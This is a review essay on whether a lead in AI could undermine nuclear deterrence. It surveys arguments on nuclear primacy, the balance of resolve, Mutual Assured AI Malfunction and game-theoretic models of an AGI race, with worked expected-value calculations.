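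But the rival would go through the same explosion seven months later, and progress might have slowed by then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any single level of ability lets an AI overpower everything below it. They suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Dominance would then depend on the size of the gap when the leading state acts, and spies could shrink that gap by stealing the model.

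Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would still need two to five years to build the satellites, interceptors and missiles for a disarming strike. A rival only seven months behind would have equally good AI long before then. He gives two reasons why the gap might grow. AI companies are close to one another today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments could stop once they treated those secrets as a matter of national security. Better AI would also help its owner make further improvements. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that a lead would last for years.

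Slow construction also hurts the lagging state. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If a rival used AI to find a way to track these submarines in the 2030s, the United States could not design and build a replacement fleet in time.

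*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, makes a similar point about the Cold War. Each new weapon arrived slowly enough for the other side to respond. If the United States had possessed fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. A state whose AI did decades of weapons research in a few years might be in the same position.

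### What primacy would buy

Pimpale suggests that if a state with primacy built its forces openly, a rival that saw no hope of retaliating might give in without a fight.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, examine how much an AI lead would matter. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can solve complex problems and achieve goals in the real world extremely well. They ask readers to imagine the Allies fighting the Second World War with tens of millions of scientists like Robert Oppenheimer, and gaining tens of millions more with every new data centre. A country with AGI might defeat any other in a conventional war. But Goldstein and Salib argue that who builds AGI first matters less than whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence.

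If an AI lead undermines nuclear deterrence, one country could become the only nuclear-armed state in the world. It could then demand tribute by threatening annihilation, or annex territory. If deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It would probably win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides without attacking each other directly, and it might start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it would find it much harder to project military power abroad and probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

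Goldstein and Salib are unsure which of these would happen. They point out that nuclear weapons are simple, that hackers cannot reach them through a network, and that seawater limits what sensors can detect, but they think AI might be able to attack the systems that carry launch orders. A frightened government could also make its arsenal harder to disarm. It might let more people order a launch, set up a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it, or even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. All of these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

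Pimpale describes a quieter form of coercion. A leading state that expected its advantage to grow would agree to a treaty only if the treaty gave it more than it could get by waiting. It might ask a rival for minerals, farmland or access to markets, or ask it to give up its claims in space. Giving up those claims could seem a minor concession during negotiations but might shut the rival out of most future wealth. He thinks the lagging state should usually accept, because the terms would be worse a few years later.

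Primacy may not bring obedience. According to Pimpale, the United States briefly had primacy over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the Soviet Union did not become its subordinate. American leaders may not have been sure enough of their advantage to use it, and a future leader might have the same doubts.

A leading state might also be able to dominate without primacy. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a state that makes one demand at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war, while its economy and conventional forces pull further ahead. Nuclear weapons would then only give the lagging state time, which would help only if it had AI of its own. On this reasoning, China would probably hold out because it has an AI industry. Russia might decline until it was vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was, and smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to subdue.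 The main danger, as the essay concedes, is that nobody can predict which demand a leader will see as worth a nuclear war.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Later writers define the term differently. Pimpale says a state has this advantage if it can disarm all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Patell and Guest (2026) set a higher bar in *Demonstrating Restraint*, requiring that the state can get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely.

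The differences between these definitions can hide a step in the argument, because evidence that a state could disarm all others is not evidence that it could stay ahead permanently. A state that disarmed all others would immediately meet Pimpale's definition, but it would meet Patell and Guest's only if it could also stay ahead permanently.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody followed and that enforced itself. World government is therefore only one kind of singleton, and it would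 not be one if there were space colonies independent of it.

Bostrom thinks a decisive lead in AI could take a state beyond hegemony, because that state could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up. He considers it more likely than not that some kind of singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, will eventually form. He bases this partly on the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions, so his forecast does not depend on one state winning an AI race.

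The support for the argument gets thinner towards the end:

| Step | What supporters offer | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting lead in AI | AI that speeds up AI research; stricter secrecy | Partly argued, but how long it would last is an assumption |
| Cheap weapons | Company accounts and component prices | Argued, though the accounts do not show a tenfold saving |
| Nuclear primacy | Known technologies, built in far greater numbers | Argued, but untested |
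| Coercion | A state that cannot retaliate would have to yield | Mostly assumed |
| Dominance over all rivals | Often just the definition of decisive strategic advantage | Assumed |
| A singleton | The leading state could stop others from catching up | Suggested, without a detailed argument |

Some formal work assumes that a lead in AI brings dominance. In Tan's model of the race, the first state to build AGI that serves its aims dominates the second absolutely, in every domain. The model can show how governments would behave if they believed this, but not that they would be right.

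### Fear of primacy before anyone has it

Governments may act on that belief long before anyone has built the weapons. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrent to build more warheads, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also interfere with one another's satellites and attack the chip and AI industries behind the threat. President Ronald Reagan's proposed space-based defences never entered service, but Pimpale notes that the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its stockpile in the 1980s in response to American work on missile defence.

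Rendall and colleagues agree that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could be dangerous in a crisis, but they are less sure that a lagging state would start a war to stop its rival's AI programme. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion might change that. They point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

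A lagging state might most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to threaten a country's survival. It would have to believe that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was about to gain it, and that the United States would use it this way. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it held, they would put the risk of being trampled at 12.5 percent. If they also thought trampling was as bad as nuclear war, even an attack certain to stop the American programme would make sense only if its chance of starting such a war was below 12.5 percent. If they gave each a 90 percent chance instead, the limit would rise to about 73 percent.

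Even a private company's success could strengthen those beliefs. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest explore how the United States could show that it would not trample anyone even if it could, though they do not claim that this is the best option. If this lowered the third belief from 50 percent to 10 percent, the risk as China sees it would fall from 12.5 percent to 2.5 percent. But the United States would make its promise while rivals could still punish it for breaking its word, and they would have to keep trusting it after they had lost that power. The leaders who made the promise might also be out of office by then.

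## The case that nuclear deterrence will outlast AI

A nuclear power can punish a broken promise as long as it can retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani do not expect AI to take that ability from any great power. They make this case in their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and develop it in an 80,000 Hours interview released in March 2026. They accept that AI will strengthen economies and armed forces, perhaps enormously, but argue that no state could use those advantages to control a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

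### The balance of nerves

Winter-Levy takes his account of nuclear bargaining from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis. He says that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the balance of power matters less than the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about a dispute, and will run a higher risk of nuclear war over it, tends to win.

A threat to start a nuclear war outright is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can put missiles on alert or send ships into disputed waters, and each step adds to the danger that an accident or a misreading will start a war nobody wants. The side less willing to accept that danger backs down.

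A simple calculation shows why wealth counts for so little here. Suppose that, compared with backing down, standing firm gains a state V if the other side gives way and costs it D if war follows. If the risk of war is r, standing firm is worth (1 − r)V − rD, so the state should hold out as long as

r < V / (V + D)

Suppose a war would do each side 1,000 units of harm. If Russia values a disputed territory at 250 and the United States values it at 50, Russia will accept a risk of war of up to 20 percent and the United States only about 5 percent. The formula does not include the size of either economy. If AI widened the gap between them from fifteenfold to a hundredfold, the result would be the same unless the growth also changed the two sides' stakes or how badly a war would hurt them.

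The formula also shows why coercion has limits, since a larger demand usually gives the other side more to lose. If the United States threatened the survival of the Russian government, and Russian leaders valued its survival at 1,000, they would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Winter-Levy puts territorial integrity and regime survival among the core interests on which a nuclear power can hold out against almost anyone. It lacks that protection on matters it cares less about, and a state with much better AI might win many of those disputes.

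Winter-Levy's most extreme example is North Korea. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. The example is weaker than it seems because North Korea resisted American pressure for decades before it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Russia is a better example, though it too has other means of resisting, including a large army.

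### Superior arsenals and automated threats

Jervis expected political outcomes to have little to do with either the nuclear or the conventional balance, according to a summary quoted in *Variable MADness*. By contrast, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, an article in International Organization, argues that a superior arsenal helps a state win nuclear crises, because the side that would suffer less in a war can accept more risk. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, reject both this argument and the pursuit of superiority that its supporters recommend.

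This dispute matters a great deal for AI. In the example above, the United States could outlast Russia over the territory by cutting its expected losses from 1,000 to below 200, without having to destroy every Russian weapon. If the Russian government's survival were at stake, the United States would have to cut them to below 50 to prevail. AI that made a first strike and missile defences fairly good, but far from perfect, might therefore shift the balance of resolve on issues of middling importance but not on core ones.

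Winter-Levy acknowledges that experts disagree about how much an imperfect strike would achieve. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, disagreed, writing that leaders would see a decision costing even one city as "recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder" (quoted in Boyd 2016). If Bundy was right, D hardly falls until a strike is nearly perfect. Winter-Levy calls the question political rather than technological, so advances in sensors or interceptors cannot settle it.

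AI might also affect which side backs down in a crisis by making nuclear threats easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their 2030 scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others that a system would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and the members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down.

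The effect was modest and not entirely consistent. On average, the members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of the risk. Russia would also have trouble proving that it had given up control. But the experiment suggests an advantage that does not require the best AI, since the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system during the Cold War. The state most willing to gamble is the most likely to gain from it, and that may well be the weaker state.

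Leaders also differ in nerve. The political scientist Rose McDermott and a co-author attribute the outcomes of nuclear brinkmanship partly to leaders' tolerance of risk and their emotional self-control. A government that correctly judged how much its rival cared about an issue could still misjudge that rival's leader.

### Cheap ways to stay hidden

All of this assumes that the weaker state can still retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that it will be able to, because nuclear powers have been countering each other's new weapons for 80 years and the defender has the easier task. The defender only has to leave the attacker in serious doubt, and it can often do this without advanced AI, for instance by hanging nets over roads or building dummy launchers.

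Even a better engine would help a mobile launcher survive. Suppose a satellite spots the launcher and the attacker's missiles arrive half an hour later. At 30 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, and covering it with nuclear explosions would take four times as many warheads. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but doubling the speed would still make it much harder.

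AI can also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine". The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives examples, including false images in an enemy's satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. It concludes that a decisive lead in this contest may be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time.

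In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, however, Bracken (2026) writes that AI, combined with other technologies, has made it possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. But he also thinks no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find something better.

The Cold War record is mixed. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, notes that the Soviet nuclear force was small and very vulnerable in 1962, but by the end of the decade it had roughly caught up with the American one and become much harder to destroy. American dominance under the sea, however, began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War. Winter-Levy concedes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between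 Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean.

A superpower with every reason to adapt can lag behind in one field for decades. The Soviet Union still kept its second-strike capability because it had other forces, and the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. This is reassuring for Russia and China, which also spread their weapons across land, sea and air, but less so for Britain, which has only submarines.

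### A strike that nobody can rehearse

An attacker could never try out the whole plan. Winter-Levy points out that it cannot practise on every enemy submarine, or test its malware on the rival's real command network, where an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to test the malware on a model of the network, and the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of how the network works, which is one of the rival's best-kept secrets.

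Engineers who want to be 95 percent confident that a device works at least 99 percent of the time need about 300 tests in a row without a failure. No one has ever tested a disarming strike, so an AI trained on past examples would have none to learn from. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists several reasons not to trust AI with nuclear decisions, including the lack of training data and the risk that opponents will manipulate a system's inputs.

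An attacker can test some parts of a strike, though. A navy can try a new sensor on its own submarines, then quietly follow a rival's and check whether they return to port when the system predicts. It cannot test how the rival would react to an attack. Lalwani gives the example of British submarine commanders, who open a letter from the prime minister if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order them to retaliate, and an attacker would not know its contents even after cutting every British communications link.

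More intelligence would not remove this kind of uncertainty. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, compares it to the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan succeeded brilliantly, but the French and British could have cut off and encircled the German army if they had understood it sooner. Weisiger, a political scientist who reached much the same conclusions as Winter-Levy and Lalwani, thinks a highly capable AI might identify the best available gamble, but that the gamble could still fail.

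In Lalwani's scenario, a president would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's assessment that it had found all of China's weapons. Leaders have disbelieved much stronger evidence. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, but some senior officials in Washington did not believe the Soviets had the bomb until they saw further intelligence.

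Leaders may also trust a machine's output more than it deserves, a tendency called automation bias that Schwartz and Horowitz warn about. A system that had been right about everything else for years would be hard to doubt. A president who believed an enemy strike was coming anyway would also need much less confidence to order an attack. The argument from doubt is therefore strongest in peacetime, when a leader can safely do nothing.

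Winter-Levy adds that leaders may hold back even when they could win. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. But the American arsenal was small for most of that time and could not have guaranteed a quick victory, which weakens this evidence.

### Fast jumps and arms races

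Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence depends on threatened states adapting at least as fast as AI gives their rivals a military advantage. If a state adapts more slowly, a window of vulnerability opens in which a rival could strike with an unusually good chance of success. This could happen if AI improved greatly within weeks or months, or if a government responded slowly to more ordinary progress.

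America's Columbia-class submarines, which are slow to build, show how wide such a window could be. In an example from OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last submarine was deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

The most worrying advances might be invisible. Rivals would see a vast missile defence being built, but they might not notice if AI suddenly became much better at finding launchers in satellite images the United States already had. This leaves a serious gap in the argument that each measure meets a countermeasure, because a state cannot counter a measure it does not know about. It can take precautions anyway, but those cost money, and a government that sees no threat may put them off.

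Winter-Levy thinks some obstacles would remain even after a very fast jump in AI capabilities. Armed forces would still have to test the new systems and rewrite their plans, and leaders would have to accept a risk of nuclear war, which they can picture far more vividly than the consequences of losing an AI race. He is right that the attacker's institutions would move slowly, but so would the defender's. The delay protects the defender only if the attacker has to change more than the defender does.

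They also admit that successful deterrence could be dangerous. Frightened states take precautions, such as larger arsenals and looser control over launches, that make accidents more likely, especially in countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. They therefore want governments to check nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit and to stop describing AI as a wonder weapon that one side must get first.

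An arms race is already under way, mostly for reasons other than AI. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's arsenal to grow to about 1,500 warheads by 2035. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Fear of AI would add to the already strong pressure to expand nuclear arsenals.

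### Several powers, still armed

If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, several sovereign great powers will survive the arrival of advanced AI. One of them may be far richer than the rest and win most contests over trade, technology and influence, but it could not disarm the others or dictate how they govern themselves. That would rule out a world government created by conquest, but not one formed by agreement among states. Weisiger goes further and doubts that even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly could achieve hegemony.

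These powers might still fight each other. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) suggests that war between them is likely to remain rare where leaders fear that fighting would escalate by accident. That fear did not prevent India and Pakistan from fighting for several days in May 2025, when Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence protects them only if an ally extends it to them. A state with superior AI could put much more pressure on Vietnam or Brazil than on Russia. Vietnam and Brazil might look for a nuclear-armed protector or consider building their own nuclear weapons. Macron has already offered other European states a version of such protection, which he calls "forward deterrence".

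## The case that rivals would hold each other back by threatening sabotage

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is weakest if AI improves too fast for a threatened state to protect its nuclear weapons. Such a state might attack its rival's AI project instead of waiting for the result. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would be ready to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that this prospect could hold them all back. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data. Eric Schmidt had published *Genesis* with Kissinger and Mundie a few months earlier.

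### How the threat would work

The argument starts with an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. A recursion could set off the intelligence explosion that many forecasts of dominance rely on, or its owner could lose control of the AI. Either outcome would endanger rivals, and American promises of peaceful intentions, for example, would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore conclude that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects".

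Rivals could probably sabotage a state's bid for dominance in AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres that are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Rivals could also interfere covertly, launch open cyberattacks or physically attack the infrastructure. If every state expects its rivals to respond, a bid for dominance looks like a waste of money and a serious risk.

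Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme. They held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The case shows that governments seriously consider preventive attacks but may not carry them out. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But neither China in the early 1960s nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China now do.

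The idea of attacking datacentres is older than MAIM. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for states to agree to halt frontier AI development and to be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. Such a strike would enforce a rule that many states had accepted, whereas under MAIM a state could attack on its own judgment of the danger, without any agreement.

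### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will end up in some form of MAIM whether or not anyone plans it, and they propose ways to make it less dangerous. Governments would settle on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that nobody mistook a small disruption for the start of a war. They would build large datacentres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also reveal enough about their projects for rivals to tell a dangerous project from a datacentre that runs consumer chatbots. Later, AI systems might help with inspections, and rivals might share an off-switch.

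The oddest proposal is that states should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage. A government that buried its datacentres would seem to be preparing a bid for dominance, and its rivals might attack before the work was finished. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep capable AI away from terrorists, and a model that a foreign intelligence service can easily reach is harder to keep from anyone else. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a trailing state could stay competitive by stealing its rival's model, and would then have less reason to sabotage the project.

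MAIM would be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify better. Hendrycks and colleagues describe leaving MAIM through a slow intelligence recursion under human supervision.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
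|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A judgment that the rival is close to dominance |
| When the state acts | After the attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| Whether it must know who is responsible | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, since fear of sabotage can deter whoever the saboteur is |
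| Whether the target can recover | Not for a very long time | Often, perhaps within months |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that the enemy cannot destroy | AI projects that the enemy can disrupt |

Timing matters most because a state that relies on sabotage may lose its chance if it waits, so it has to act on a warning. A state with submarines at sea can wait out a false alarm, since it can still retaliate if the attack turns out to be real. In this respect MAIM resembles launch on warning. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation.

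Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging a threat of prevention by the standards of a threat of retaliation. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived for decades even though its assumptions, such as that leaders are rational, have not always held. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects MAIM just because the analogy is loose, but it doesn't remove the pressure to act early.

### Whether a state could see the danger coming

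*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two ways a government could misread its rival. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design until China had already won.

Chips and datacentres are a poor guide to a rival's progress, because progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold, a political scientist, also warns that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that spies would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying is provocative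 in itself, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too.

Most alarms could be false even if intelligence services detect most real cases. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that intelligence services notice 90 percent of real cases but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when nothing is happening. In 100 such years they would raise about 14 alarms, of which nine or ten would be false. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent, more than four in five alarms would be correct.

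Each side would also know that the other might be about to act on a false alarm. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state attacks because it expects to be attacked, much as a state that fears a nuclear first strike may think it worthwhile to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least includes measures to improve it. They also say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a government that had prepared sabotage and publicly promised to use it would probably attack sooner after a false alarm. The projections are only somewhat reassuring, because nobody has yet observed a full recursion.

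### Where the line lies

A state that wants to avoid sabotage needs to know what would provoke it. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a recursion would probably develop gradually, as companies hand more of their research over to AI. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the leading state could add computing power a little at a time, so that its rival never saw an obvious moment to intervene.

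Hendrycks and Khoja think the line is clear enough when a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Talks could clarify what each side would tolerate. If talks failed, mild sabotage would show a state that it had gone too far.

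The comparison with the grid is weaker than it looks because a recursion could happen without rivals knowing, whereas everyone would know about a blackout, even if they disagreed about how bad it was. Companies also have little to gain from blacking out a foreign city, but Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning a recursion.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could then use better transparency to draw the line earlier. But an earlier line would forbid more ordinary research and be harder for governments to accept.

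### Whether the threat would stop anyone

In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, published the best-known critique of MAIM. One of their objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid the attack.

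How strongly a threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance depends on how much the state making the bid would lose, as the rule for standing firm in a nuclear crisis shows. Suppose a successful bid is worth V and the state would lose C if a rival's attack succeeded. The bid has a positive expected value as long as the chance of a successful attack is below V / (V + C). If a successful bid is worth 100 and sabotage would waste an investment of 10, the state should go ahead unless that chance is above 91 percent. If the state would instead lose 1,000 to nuclear retaliation, a chance of just over 9 percent would be enough to stop it.

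A bigger prize makes restraint even harder. If superintelligence might bring almost unlimited wealth and power, hardly any chance of sabotage would be high enough to deter a state from pursuing it. Each side would then do better by racing, so mutual restraint would not be an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side can gain by changing course alone). The loser might also share in the new wealth, which would give it less reason to risk attacking the leader.

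Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would help even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. If it continued despite mild sabotage, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue in the face of such a response.

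On this reply, a state that defies the threat risks losing more than its programme. If possible escalation raised C from 10 to 100, the state would stop once the chance of attack reached 50 percent, instead of 91 percent. But the extra deterrence comes from the danger of war, which the RAND critics fear. In a passage Mazarr quotes, they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state which reached superintelligence first could block the attack. But sabotage may not need to do that much damage. If China is about seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates, delaying the leading American project by six months would remove most of its lead.

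Delaney counts MAIM as having worked if it causes a delay of at least six months. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect superintelligence in American hands alone to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will cause such a delay, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each would give 15 percent. The estimates also depend on one another, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight.

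Delaney stresses that whether MAIM is likely is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Someone who thinks researchers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long delay might accept some risk of war to get that delay, while someone more worried about nuclear winter would not.

### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one state impose its will on the rest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure so that an attack would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise draws on the Cold War for ways to make the AI ecosystem more resilient.

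The RAND paper therefore recommends much of what Hendrycks and colleagues warn against. It compares protected datacentres to protected nuclear weapons, but a protected datacentre could also help its owner find the other side's submarines. If AI advances gradually, both sides can protect their datacentres and feel safer. If recursive self-improvement could produce a sudden jump, the same protection would leave a frightened rival with fewer and more violent options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue of MAIM that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

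Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift in power might act rashly even if they were wrong. He sees little sign of this so far, because American officials assume the United States is ahead and Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest.

### Why waiting may not protect a state in the AI race

In the formula for a nuclear first strike, waiting was worth zero because a state that waits survives. Tan argues that waiting offers no such protection in a race to build AGI. In his model, two states each decide when to deploy it. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the two states divide a prize worth V, with a share S going to the loser. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The state that deploys first also pays a cost of I. On average, the two positions are worth:

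- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival go first: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. As long as the loser gets less than half the prize, going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that I is 10, D is 1,000, the AGI has an even chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing. A state should go first if the prize is worth more than 20, but it can expect to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, for instance, a state's expected loss is 460 if it goes first and 500 if it lets its rival go first. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the top of the range would rise to 2,020 and the bottom would stay at 20. The greater danger would therefore not deter any state from going first, and states would race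 at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

The race gets worse when a state trusts its own caution more than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, going first prevents an expected loss of 100, so it should deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan concludes that a serious accident might speed up the race, because each side would become more anxious to keep the technology out of the other's hands.

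The temptation to go first is as large as it is because the model assumes that the winner dominates completely, which sets S, the loser's share of the prize, close to zero. With a prize of 100, the reason to go first disappears if the loser gets 40 percent. With a prize of 1,000, the loser would have to get 49 percent. The race can therefore continue when a large prize is shared quite evenly, though an equal division would end it. The model is less suited to the future that Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, because it can only divide a prize between the two states, and a nuclear-armed loser's independence can't be divided that way.

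The result also depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is far better than losing 460 or 500. With a prize of 100, going first is better only if the rival is more than 92 percent likely to deploy. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises that figure to 96 percent, so the danger still restrains a state that is unsure what its rival will do. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, which finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of an accident exceeds the advantage of going first.

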